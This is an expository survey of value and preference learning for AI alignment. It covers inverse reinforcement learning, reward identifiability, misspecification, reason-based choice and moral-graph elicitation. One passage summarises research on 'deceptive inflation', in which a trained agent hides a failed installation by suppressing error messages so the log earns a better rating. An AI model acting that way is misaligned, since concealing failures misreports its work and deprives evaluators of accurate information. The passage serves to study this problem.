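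Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, turn this into a method for estimating the average preference of a group. They prove that with enough data the estimate is correct, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. They tested the method on simulated data and on records of people choosing between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. It did about as well as a version given the value of b, while a method that used only choices converged to a biased estimate. Language models learn from comparisons pooled across many people, so the same bias may affect them, but the standard datasets don't yet record the response times this method needs.

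The method assumes that everyone has the same b, meaning that they all need equally strong evidence before deciding. If some people are hasty, it will treat their quick answers as signs of strong feeling and give their preferences too much weight. Response times are also unreliable when people are distracted, and *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* warns that this may be a problem with online workers. A slow answer about two long texts may just mean that someone read them carefully.

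### What people will do to get something

The effort someone makes to avoid something shows how strongly they dislike it, much as a price would. If Alice walks 40 extra steps to avoid four cells of grass, each cell must be at least ten times as bad to her as a step. If she crosses the same four cells when the detour is 60 extra steps, each cell is at most 15 times as bad. These two choices narrow down the weight on grass, just as the two patients narrowed down c. Taking a detour with no extra steps would only have shown that she prefers not to walk on grass.

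Even babies seem to reason this way. Shari Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed infants an animated character that worked harder to reach one target than another. When the character could later reach either target, the infants looked longer if it went to the one it had worked less hard for, which suggests they hadn't expected this.

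Rob can only use a person's effort as evidence of what they want if he knows how unpleasant they find it. The woman who walked around the lawn to chat with her neighbour would have seemed to care a great deal about the grass, even though she enjoyed the longer walk.

### How many bits are enough?

Estimates of how much information it takes to specify what people want differ enormously. Ghosal and colleagues gave their robot 1,000 candidate reward functions, so about ten bits would identify the right one. At 0.16 bits per comparison, the robot would need more than 60 comparisons. In the example discussed earlier, the theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a minimum of about 2.3 million bits.

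The two figures rest on opposite assumptions about how much the value of one outcome reveals about the value of others. In the grid worlds, the weights on four colours determine the value of every route, while the theorem assumes that values can't be worked out from a few weights in this way. Human values probably fall between these two cases.

The number of bits also depends on the machine's initial beliefs. If Rob starts by giving the intended reward a probability of one in a thousand, he needs about ten bits to become sure of it, but only three if he starts at one in eight. So people who expect machines to learn most of what humans value from other sources can accept that values are very complex and still think a modest number of choices would be enough.

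But a large number of bits may not help if they are about the wrong thing. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. Rob's lava problem is an example: if no two routes on his training map differ in how much lava they cross, no choice between them can reveal its weight, and he needs a second map. (Some ambiguity survives in any number of environments, which is a separate problem.)

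The layout of a map can affect how much demonstrations reveal about a person's reward, even when all the features are present. Larian and colleagues generated 200 small grids with two types of cell and worked out which rewards would be consistent with perfect demonstrations in each. The range of possible rewards was narrow in some grids and much wider in others.

They then designed an algorithm to choose environments that reveal different things about the reward, along with the feedback to give in each. They tested it on two sets of 50 environments, holding back ten in each set. Using demonstrations, the algorithm needed only about five environments on average, and the learned rewards produced perfect or nearly perfect behaviour in the environments it hadn't used. Spreading the same amount of feedback at random across the available environments produced worse results. However, the algorithm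 knew the intended reward from the start and used it to work out what each environment would reveal. A robot that is still learning the reward has to choose its questions without that knowledge, and can only ask about the features it has been given.

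## Why can behaviour alone not settle what a person values?

Suppose Rob has watched Alice for so long that he can predict everything she will do. He still wouldn't know what she values, and more watching wouldn't help, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour and a false belief can look like a strange desire. He also needs to know how she gets from what she wants to what she does, and he can't learn that from her behaviour either.

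### Different rewards, same behaviour

Alice's house has a kitchen and a garden. At each step she can stay where she is or move to the other. She always goes out to the garden and stays there. Her discount factor is 0.5, so each step of delay halves a reward's value. Two quite different rewards explain what she does:

| Step | She likes being in the garden | She likes going out and hates going in |
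|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to kitchen | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen to garden | 0 | 2 |
| Garden to garden | 2 | 0 |
| Garden to kitchen | 0 | −4 |

If she likes being in the garden, staying there forever is worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, or 4 in total. From the kitchen, going out at once is worth 2, and waiting a step first is worth 1. If she instead likes going out and hates going in, those two options are still worth 2 and 1. Once she is in the garden, staying beats leaving by 3 under both rewards. Because the gaps between her options are the same, Rob couldn't tell the rewards apart even if her choices were noisy.

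The right-hand column comes from the left-hand one by potential shaping. This operation assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each state and changes the reward for every step:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, and Φ is 0 for the kitchen and 4 for the garden. Over a whole trajectory the additions cancel out, except for an amount that depends only on where Alice starts, so they don't change the best behaviour. Adding a constant to every step is a special case, provided the task never ends. If it ends when she reaches a target, an extra point per step would reward her for taking longer. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best behaviour either.

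*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that when rewards depend only on the state and the action, unlimited data from a noisy chooser with a known β leaves only one ambiguity, potential shaping. Economists often remove it by assuming a value for one action in each state. If Rob assumes that staying in the kitchen and going back to it are both worth 0, only the left-hand column fits. But Rawat and Rust (2026) warn in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption is "far from innocuous". If Alice really hates going in, Rob will have the wrong reward even though it predicts her behaviour perfectly.

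Whether this matters depends on what Rob wants the reward for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what each kind of evidence leaves undetermined about the reward, even with unlimited data.

| Evidence | What Rob still can't tell | Enough to find the best behaviour in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
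| Behaviour of someone who never errs | How much worse the rejected options are, among other things | Yes |
| Behaviour of a noisy chooser | Which potential is right | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, with β known | Nothing about steps that can actually happen | Yes |
| Comparisons without errors | How large the differences are | Not if outcomes depend on chance |

Comparisons without errors are not enough because they only give a ranking. Suppose Rob knows that Alice prefers the garden to the kitchen and the kitchen to the cellar. He can't use this ranking to choose for her between the kitchen for certain and a coin toss between the garden and the cellar.

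The answers in the last column hold only while the environment stays the same. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and Alice finds out only once she is outside. She may get 10 from a dry garden and 0 from a wet one, or 0 from a dry garden and 10 from a wet one. A trip is worth 5 on average in both cases, so she behaves identically. If Rob later looks after her in a town where it rains every day, he should keep her in under the first reward and send her out under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's consequences have different probabilities in the new environment, a reward that fits all the old behaviour can give that action any value at all. The proof assumes that the reward can depend on where a step ends, as it does in the rain example.

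Past behaviour can still be enough to predict some things about a new environment. Rawat and Rust point to results in economics showing that certain questions have the same answer under every reward that fits the old behaviour.

### Beliefs that look like desires

Every Monday Alice drives into town over an old bridge that engineers consider unsafe. A sound bridge nearby would take a little longer. Suppose the old bridge is two units better for anyone who ignores the danger, and two units worse for anyone who knows about it and minds. At β = 1, the noisy-choice model gives these probabilities:

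| What Alice knows and wants | Old bridge on one Monday | Old bridge on five Mondays running |
|---|---|---|
| Knows about the danger and minds | 12% | 0.002% |
| Knows about the danger and doesn't mind | 88% | 53% |
| Would mind, but hasn't heard about it | 88% | 53% |

If Rob assumes that Alice knows what he knows, he will conclude after five Mondays that she doesn't mind danger, because random error can't explain the same mistake every week. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) therefore treats ignorance and inconsistency as possible explanations for behaviour. Its method infers a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as a tendency to overvalue whatever comes soonest.

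This saves Rob from a false conclusion, but he still can't tell whether Alice doesn't care about the danger or doesn't know about it, since either would explain her driving equally well. The difference matters because he should leave her alone in the first case and warn her in the second. Watching her on more Mondays won't help, so he has to change what she believes by telling her about the danger, then see whether she switches bridges.

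The same problem arises when Alice is unsure what will happen. A loss that she thinks is 10% likely and rates at 40 affects her choices as much as one that she thinks is 40% likely and rates at 10, so an observer can infer only the product of probability and rating from her choices.

Rawat and Rust explain the general problem by counting unknowns. In the house with two rooms, two numbers describe Alice's behaviour: how often she goes out when she is in the kitchen, and how often she goes in when she is in the garden. To explain them, Rob needs four rewards, four beliefs about where each action leads and a discount factor. Economists usually reduce the number of unknowns by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Under that assumption, Rob would conclude that Alice doesn't mind unsafe bridges.

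*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) deals with people who are poorly informed because attention takes effort. Their choices across many environments narrow down what they want and how much effort attention takes, but only to a range of possibilities.

The same confound arises when people judge a machine's work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and the system learns to produce what they prefer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when people see only part of what the system did.

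In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then a toolkit that depends on it, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can run the second installation with a command that keeps error messages out of the log, so a failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the evaluator, and a hidden one −6 because nobody can fix it promptly. An evaluator who thinks a log without errors conceals a failure with probability p rates that log at −6p, and rates a log with a visible failure at −5. Hiding a failure therefore earns the agent a better rating when p is below 5/6, or about 83%.

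Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent makes its work look better than it is. More suspicion doesn't always help, because above 83%, an agent that honestly stops after the driver also looks bad. Training can then lead the agent to attempt the second installation even when stopping is best, just to have something to show. They call this overjustification. They prove that if what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, any agent that such training steers away from the best course must show at least one of these two faults.

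A learner that models what the evaluator believed can sometimes recover the intended reward completely, but not in the toolkit example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices determine only the average value of the two cases, just as Alice's trips determined only an average over wet and dry days. The learner could assign an enormous value to installing with messages suppressed, offset it with a low value for installing without suppressing them, and still fit every comparison.

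### When nobody knows how the person decides

So far Rob has known how Alice makes decisions, apart from some noise or a particular gap in her knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They give the observer perfect knowledge of a person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every state. They call the procedure that turns the person's reward into this policy the planner. It includes all the person's skill, biases and blunders. Their argument has six steps:

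1. Rob can test a planner and a reward only as a pair, by checking whether the planner, applied to the reward, produces Alice's policy.
2. For every possible reward, some planner passes this test. Her policy therefore rules out no reward.
3. The usual remedy in such cases is to prefer the simplest explanation, which is the one that the shortest computer program can generate.
4. Some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be.
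5. The sensible explanation is longer.
6. A preference for simplicity therefore leads Rob to an absurd explanation, and he needs assumptions that observation can't supply.

Suppose Alice sets her alarm for six every night, switches it off every morning and sleeps until eight.

| Reading | How she decides | What she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Plans well at night, gives in to sleep in the morning | To be up at six |
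| Perfectly rational | Always does what she most wants | To set the alarm and then sleep until eight |
| Perfectly anti-rational | Always does what she least wants | To leave the alarm off and then get up at six |
| Indifferent | Follows a fixed routine whatever she wants | Nothing |

Step 2 holds because a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs Alice's policy is compatible with any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever Rob does, his loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward he can't rule out.

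Step 4 needs a little more explanation. If a planner and reward fit the policy, running the planner on the reward produces that policy. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The absurd readings are barely longer than that program. For the rational reading, Rob assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and uses a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. For the anti-rational reading, he reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner pick the action with the lowest. For the indifferent reading, he sets every reward to zero.

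Rawat and Rust describe a version of the rational reading for people whose choices are noisy. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, the reward always fits the person's behaviour perfectly.

Rob can also reverse the signs in the sensible reading. If he reverses the sign of Alice's reward and adds an instruction to the planner to reverse it back, the result still fits her behaviour and is only a few characters longer. Rob therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish Alice's values from their opposite.

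Steps 3 and 5 are easier to dispute. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation can be written as a single character. The result applies only to languages in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum take little code, which seems a mild condition.

Step 5 is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out how much detail a sensible planner must contain. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to include the size of each such effect and count it as a mistake. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, across cultures and even from one conversation to the next, so it is hard to see how a short program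 could define it.

Anyone who knows Alice's planner and reward can work out her policy, but nobody can work back from her policy to the planner and reward. The pair therefore contains more information than the policy, and the extra information has to come from somewhere other than her behaviour. In the alarm example, it is the judgement that oversleeping is her mistake and setting the alarm is not. Details of her behaviour that have nothing to do with values, such as her accent and nervous habits, don't help Rob choose among the planners that fit, because all of those planners must reproduce them.

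This version also depends on step 5. If a short, general recipe could extract people's values from their behaviour, the missing information would be no longer than the recipe. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the failure of philosophers and economists to find such a recipe as evidence that none exists, though they acknowledge that this is not proof.

### What could break the tie

Rob could address this problem by watching Alice on tasks where he knows her goal, working out how she decides, and applying the result to tasks where he doesn't. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that does the first part. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the researchers set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With some restrictions on the form of the servers' beliefs, they could then infer how servers thought each direction of serve affected their chances. Applying such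 results elsewhere requires assuming that people decide in the same way when the goal is their own, but Alice may plan well at chess and badly in her daily life.

In separate work from 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data. They relied on some tasks with known rewards and on the assumption that people are close to noisily rational. Their flexible planner started out noisily rational and then adapted to a person who made systematic mistakes. An anti-rational planner is far from that starting point, so starting there helps rule it out, which a preference for simplicity couldn't do. However, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties.

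Watching Alice in more environments solves a different problem. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that observing optimal behaviour under every possible set of transition probabilities is enough to identify the reward, apart from its scale and an added constant. In 2021 Cao and colleagues proved that two environments can be enough to identify it up to a constant, if their transition probabilities differ sufficiently. In a second town where it rains on one day in ten, a trip to the garden is worth 9 to Alice if she loves dry weather and 1 if she loves rain. The effort she makes to get outside would then show which she loves.

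But these results assume that the observer knows how Alice makes decisions. An anti-rational Alice with the opposite reward would make the same choices in every town, so the observer could not distinguish her from a rational Alice by watching her in more towns.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that Rob needs what they call normative assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. For example, he might assume that when Alice complains about oversleeping, she means it. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree. The replies above already include some, such as that tennis players want to win or that people are nearly rational.

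Machines may therefore still be able to learn human values, but the theorem shows that someone has to supply part of the answer. It doesn't establish how large that part is. A machine with a good grasp of human concepts might need only a short instruction, such as to treat a body of psychological research as roughly true, though someone would still have to choose the research.

### Small errors in the model of the person

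Any assumptions about how people decide will be slightly wrong, so it matters how quickly small errors in them lead to large errors in the inferred values. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that this depends on which model of decision-making the learner uses. If a learner assumes that a person never makes mistakes, the theory guarantees nothing about the values it infers once the person makes any mistake.

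The noisy-choice model is more forgiving. If Rob only wants to find the best behaviour, Alice's errors can follow any pattern, provided that she sometimes takes every action and takes the best one most often in every situation. That still excludes the alarm clock, because she oversleeps every morning. If Rob wants to rank all ways of behaving correctly, the only error he can afford is a wrong β. (This holds for unlimited data. With limited data, as Ghosal and colleagues found, a wrong β does have a cost.)

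Rob must also get Alice's discount factor and the probabilities of each action's outcomes exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, however small the error in either, the inferred reward can be at a distance of at least 0.5 from the intended one. On their scale, two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all ways of behaving identically and at distance 1 if they rank them in reverse. In 2022 they had expected that a small error in the discount factor or the probabilities would produce only a small error in the reward.

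Behaviour alone cannot settle what a person values because of potential shaping. In the house with two rooms, suppose the potential of the garden is 4,000 instead of 4. If Rob assumes a discount factor of 0.5, the resulting reward explains Alice's behaviour perfectly, because the amounts added by shaping cancel. But if her discount factor is really 0.51, they don't quite cancel. Each step in the garden carries a leftover penalty of 40, which far outweighs the 2 she gets from being there. The reward Rob inferred therefore makes staying in the kitchen her best choice under her own discount factor.

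Rob would pick such a reward only by bad luck, and a learner that favours small numbers would never pick one. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the candidate rewards might avoid the problem, but the candidates must still include the intended reward.

They also prove that small errors in observing the policy itself can be just as damaging. At β = 1, someone who prefers the path to the lawn by 0.02 units takes it 50.5% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference takes it 49.5% of the time, so an error of one percentage point is enough to mistake one for the other. This example is less alarming than the theorem, since a person who barely cares loses little when Rob gets their preference backwards.

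Other results are more encouraging. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) also shows that tiny errors in the model of the person can cause large errors in the reward, but it identifies conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. In its experiments, which covered several biases and environments, better models of people consistently led to better rewards. Skalse and Abate object that one of the conditions is obscure and that another, that a single reward fits best, rarely holds in practice. Lang and colleagues prove a similar result for evaluators with a partial view. If the evaluator's choices would identify the value of every trajectory, up to a constant, given a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs, then a small error in that model causes only a small error in those values.

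All these models treat the person's way of deciding as fixed, but people are often still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. They first assume the observer knows only that the learner's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. An observer who always guesses that the latest choice was the best one does almost as well as the learner. But no method can guarantee recovering the whole reward, because the learner may stop trying the alternatives before their choices show how much worse those alternatives are.

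If the learner instead settles into the noisy-choice pattern, they still choose every option now and then, so an observer who knows β can also learn how much the options differ in value to them. A film service could therefore learn how much a viewer dislikes westerns only if the viewer still watches one occasionally.

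## What is a reason for a choice, and what does it add to a preference?

A dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and takes nothing. If the basket had held a second apple, she would have taken the first one. No single ranking of the options fits both choices, because adding a second apple doesn't change whether the first ranks above taking nothing. An observer who knows only her choices would have to call her inconsistent.

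A person's choices may seem inconsistent until we learn that she thinks it rude to take the last piece of fruit. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, used such cases to argue that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as their objectives, values or norms.

### Reasons that move people and reasons that should

Politeness is the guest's motivating reason, the consideration that moved her. A normative reason counts for or against an act whether or not it moves anyone. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, give the example of a reckless driver who isn't motivated by the danger to himself and others, although it is a normative reason for him to slow down. People also sometimes act on considerations that aren't normative reasons, or that others find deplorable. Behaviour is evidence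 of what moves people, so a machine that infers reasons from it still needs a way to determine which of them it should serve.

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson gave an influential account of motivating reasons, in which a reason pairs a desire with a belief, and "desire" is broad enough to include a sense of duty. The guest wants to be polite and believes that leaving the last apple is polite. If she thought the kitchen was full of apples, the same desire would give her no reason to leave this one.

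Davidson also held that the pair must cause the act. Suppose the guest is on a diet too. She then has two reasons to leave the apple, but if only politeness led her to leave it, politeness is the reason she left it. The difference shows when a second apple appears, because a guest who held back only out of politeness takes one, while a guest who held back because of her diet doesn't.

### From reasons to choices

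Standard choice theory takes a person's basic preferences as given. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2012) and related papers derive them from reasons. The fullest version of this theory, *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016), has three parts.

The first is a set of properties, which resemble features but can depend on the situation as well as the option. A yoghurt may be low-fat wherever it is sold, but it is the cheapest on the shelf only in some shops. Other properties belong to the situation alone, such as music playing in the shop.

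The second part specifies which properties motivate the person in each context. A shopper may notice fat and flavour but ignore how the yoghurt was produced. The motivating properties can change between contexts only if the contexts differ in some listed property. Without this rule, a modeller could explain any choice that didn't fit the model by claiming that the person's mood had changed.

The third part is a ranking of bundles of properties. The person sees each option as the bundle of motivating properties it has in that context:

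bundle of option x in context K = (properties of x in K) ∩ (properties that motivate the person in K)

The symbol ∩ means "in both sets". The person then chooses an option whose bundle ranks highest. For Sen's guest, the relevant properties are getting a fruit and being polite, and she ranks {fruit, polite} first, {polite} second and {fruit} third. With one apple in the basket, taking it gives her {fruit} and leaving it gives her {polite}, so she leaves it. With two apples, taking one gives her {fruit, polite}, so she takes one.

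Dietrich and List illustrate the theory with guests choosing fruit from a basket. Bonnie always takes the largest fruit. Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind and considers size only after that. William behaves like Pauline unless the basket contains chocolate-covered fruit, whose smell makes him forget to be polite.

| Basket | Bonnie takes | Pauline takes | William takes |
|---|---|---|---|
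| Two big bananas, one small apple | A banana | A banana | A banana |
| One big banana, two small apples | The banana | An apple | An apple |
| One big banana, two small apples, one small chocolate-covered pear | The banana | An apple | The banana |

All three take a banana from the first basket, but Bonnie chooses it only for its size, while Pauline also requires that it not be the last one. When only one banana is left, Bonnie takes it and Pauline doesn't. An observer who had recorded only that each preferred a banana to an apple would have predicted the same choice for both.

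The noisy-choice model can lead to the wrong conclusion here if it lacks the right feature. Suppose Rob, who knows only the sizes of the fruits, sees Pauline choose once from each of the first two baskets. She takes a big fruit and then a small one, so the model fits her choices best if size makes no difference to her. But she does care about size, and neither choice was a mistake.

### Predicting choices from a new menu

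Unlike a ranking of familiar options, a ranking of properties can apply to a fruit the guest has never seen, as long as the fruit has those properties. Dietrich and List define three rules for predicting choices from new menus. The most cautious rule allows a prediction only if the new menu offers exactly the same combinations of properties as a menu already observed. A bolder rule ignores properties of the options that don't motivate the person. The boldest also ignores properties of the context, unless they have been seen to change what motivates the person.

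William's choices show the risk of using a bold rule. Suppose Rob has seen him take an apple from a basket like the third one, but with a plain pear. If someone then replaces the plain pear with a chocolate-covered one, the first two rules make no prediction, because Rob has never observed William near chocolate. The boldest rule predicts that William will take an apple again, but he takes the banana.

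William's ranking of bundles stays the same, and only what he notices changes. The 2013 version of the theory explains some changes of mind in this way. Suppose a voter ranks a health plan that is cheap for her and open to everyone first, then one that is open to everyone but expensive for her, then one that is cheap for her but excludes other people. If only her own costs motivate her, she will prefer the cheap plan that excludes people to the expensive one that covers everyone. Once access for others also motivates her, she will prefer the expensive plan, although she still weighs cost and access the same way.

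Dietrich and List prove that a single ranking can account for all such changes exactly when two conditions hold. First, the person must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating reasons for or against them. Second, a new reason that applies to neither of two options must not change the person's preference between them.

The theory gives less guidance on how to find the motivating properties. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste. If the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, a preference for red cups predicts the choice just as well. If we stipulate that only the person's real reasons count as motivating properties, the theory presupposes the notion of a reason instead of explaining it.

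Schwarz also points out that many ordinary reasons aren't properties anyone cares about. People carry umbrellas because it is raining, but they care about staying dry, and the rain matters only because it makes the umbrella useful. In Davidson's terms, they believe that it is raining and desire to stay dry. Rob needs to know both the belief and the desire to predict that someone who took an umbrella yesterday will leave it at home today.

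### The case against starting from preferences

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in line with people's intentions or values, mostly start from preferences rather than reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide this "preferentist" approach into four theses and dispute each one.

One thesis is that people approximately maximise a utility function, which represents what they value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's errors are systematic, and suggest modelling people as making sensible use of limited time and attention. They think this may also avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, but it could do so only by assuming that people are roughly rational, which their behaviour alone can't establish.

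Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a utility function makes every pair of options comparable. Someone may have to choose between staying poor in a democracy and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option better without thinking them equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher income in one country should settle the matter, but it may not. A single number for each option can't represent this. They propose a model in which a person judges the options by each value separately, weighs those judgements against one another as far as possible, and then decides. The model can leave some pairs unranked.

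Another thesis is that a rational agent maximises expected utility, and that researchers should design and analyse AI systems accordingly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an agent can be rational without doing this. For example, a tool might have coherent preferences within its task that no overall utility function represents. They also argue that maximising expected utility isn't enough for rationality, because the theory includes no standard for which preferences are acceptable. The reckless driver, for instance, might maximise his expected utility perfectly.

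The third thesis is that a system is aligned with a person if it satisfies that person's preferences. But preferences change over time and between contexts. A machine serving William would have to decide whether to satisfy his preferences from before or after he smells the chocolate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant follow the standards of a good assistant instead.

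The last thesis extends this to groups, saying that the system should combine their members' preferences and then satisfy the combined preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that combined preferences reflect people's welfare or what they would find acceptable. They want the people affected to negotiate standards for each role that an AI system fills.

These arguments are brief, as the paper acknowledges, and they can be accepted or rejected separately. Someone could accept that a machine should follow negotiated standards and still use a reward function to model how a person chooses. Following standards also leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because the machine still has to work out what people meant by them.

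There is some evidence that the field relies on preferences in this way. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most left values undefined and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, likewise describes a tendency to assume that a machine aligned with preferences is also aligned with values. However, Ahmed and colleagues built on the critique by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, so their reading of the papers isn't an independent test of it. They also collected commonly cited papers by working outwards from four canonical ones, so their findings reflect the most influential work more than the whole field.

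### Can a reward function contain the reasons?

A defender of reward functions can answer that all these cases only show that someone left out a feature. Pauline's reward function could give 2 points for a big fruit, 1 for a medium one and 0 for a small one, plus 3 if the fruit isn't the last of its kind. An apple from the second basket then scores 3 and the banana scores 2, so she takes an apple. The same weights reproduce all her other choices. For William, the 3 points apply only when the basket has no chocolate-covered fruit. Any other reason that affects choices can go into the reward in the same way, if each outcome is described in enough detail.

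This is correct, but the same argument would work for any choices the guest made. If we count a banana from Monday's basket and a banana from Tuesday's basket as different options, each option appears on only one menu. Some reward function will then fit whatever the guest does, but we can't use it to predict Wednesday's choice. Dietrich and List show formally that redescribing the options in this way can make any pattern of choice fit a preference ranking.

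Reasons alone do not solve this problem. Dietrich and List concede that their theory becomes empty if it allows properties such as "being this banana in this basket". Both approaches can make predictions only after someone has specified which descriptions are allowed. Dietrich and List compare this to how astronomers explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by postulating an unseen planet, Vulcan, instead of giving up Newton's theory. A scientist can always protect a theory by changing the assumptions around it, but the new assumptions need independent support.

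They suggest limiting the list of properties by leaving out psychologically implausible ones, such as whether a yoghurt's label has an even number of letters. The properties counted as motivating should also, as far as possible, make a visible difference to choices, be few in number, and stay the same across contexts. The last two aims can conflict. William's behaviour fits either a short list that changes when there is chocolate or a longer one that stays the same.

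A reason adds a claim about which description of the options the person was using, and a reward function could express that claim too. The claim that Pauline is polite is informative because politeness also predicts what she will do with the last slice of cake or the last empty chair.

The choice of description also affects how to help. If a reward function makes an exception for chocolate, it treats William's greed as one of his tastes. If he has instead lost sight of something he still cares about, a good host might remind him of it. His choices fit both readings, much as Alice's alarm clock fitted more than one account of what she wanted. Dietrich and List therefore suggest using other evidence, including what people say. They think people may know more about which properties they considered than about what made them consider those properties.

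### Asking people what they attend to

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect people's values by asking them. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend needs it to be open, which is merely instrumental, but wants it to be intimate enough for a real conversation, which reflects a value.

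The study had 500 participants, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another came from the parent of a boy who wouldn't do his homework, and the third was about the weapons used by the rioters of 6 January 2021. Participants said what the chatbot should consider in its answer. The language model GPT-4 then interviewed them about what they pay attention to when they make such choices themselves. If someone began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about the choices and experiences behind it.

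The interview ended with a "values card" for about 97% of participants. The card lists what a person attends to when acting on a value, so it is more specific than a word like "honesty". One person who values honesty may attend to how strong the evidence for a claim is, while another may attend to whether the words feel true to who they are.

Participants next read short stories, also written by GPT-4, in which someone moves from one value to another. They judged whether the person had become wiser, meaning that the new value clarified what mattered about the old one or balanced it with other concerns. When a majority agreed, the researchers added a link from the old value to the new. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 links. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for web pages, which gives a value more weight if the values that lead to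 it are also highly ranked.

The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 89.1% of participants felt well represented by it. When the researchers showed people where their own value was in the graph, 89% thought its position was fair. The process also scored higher on every relevant survey question than Collective Constitutional AI, in which people vote on short statements about how an AI should behave.

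It is less clear that the graph identifies wiser values. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may be due to persuasive writing, a risk Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that the values of people with relevant experience rose to the top. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had or considered an abortion, and the most common value in those conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part. But only 22% of those conversations, or about 13, produced that value, and its rank by direct votes fell slightly.

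Another test measured whether values carry over to new situations. Participants endorsed values collected for their own question 38.2% of the time and values collected for other questions 38.3% of the time. This is weaker evidence that the values generalise than it seems, because the researchers had selected the values shown partly for their similarity to the participant's own. A person who cares about autonomy would probably endorse a similar value whichever question it came from.

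The graph also leaves out about 4% of the conflicts, because the researchers found no value that both sides could accept as wiser. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the study can't show whether this would improve a model's behavior.

The cards contain both normative reasons, which concern what a chatbot should consider, and motivating reasons, which concern what a person attends to when choosing. People can sincerely endorse a card as an account of what matters to them even if the considerations on it had little influence on their past choices.

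## Do machines learn better when people say why they chose?

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what comparisons can miss. A robot arm has to fetch a box large enough to hold a child's toys. In every comparison, a person watches it pick up a large red box in one video and a small blue box in the other, and she always prefers the first. She cares about size, but a reward model, the network that learns to predict her preferences, can get every answer right by using only colour. Given a large blue box and a small red one, the robot may then fetch the small one.

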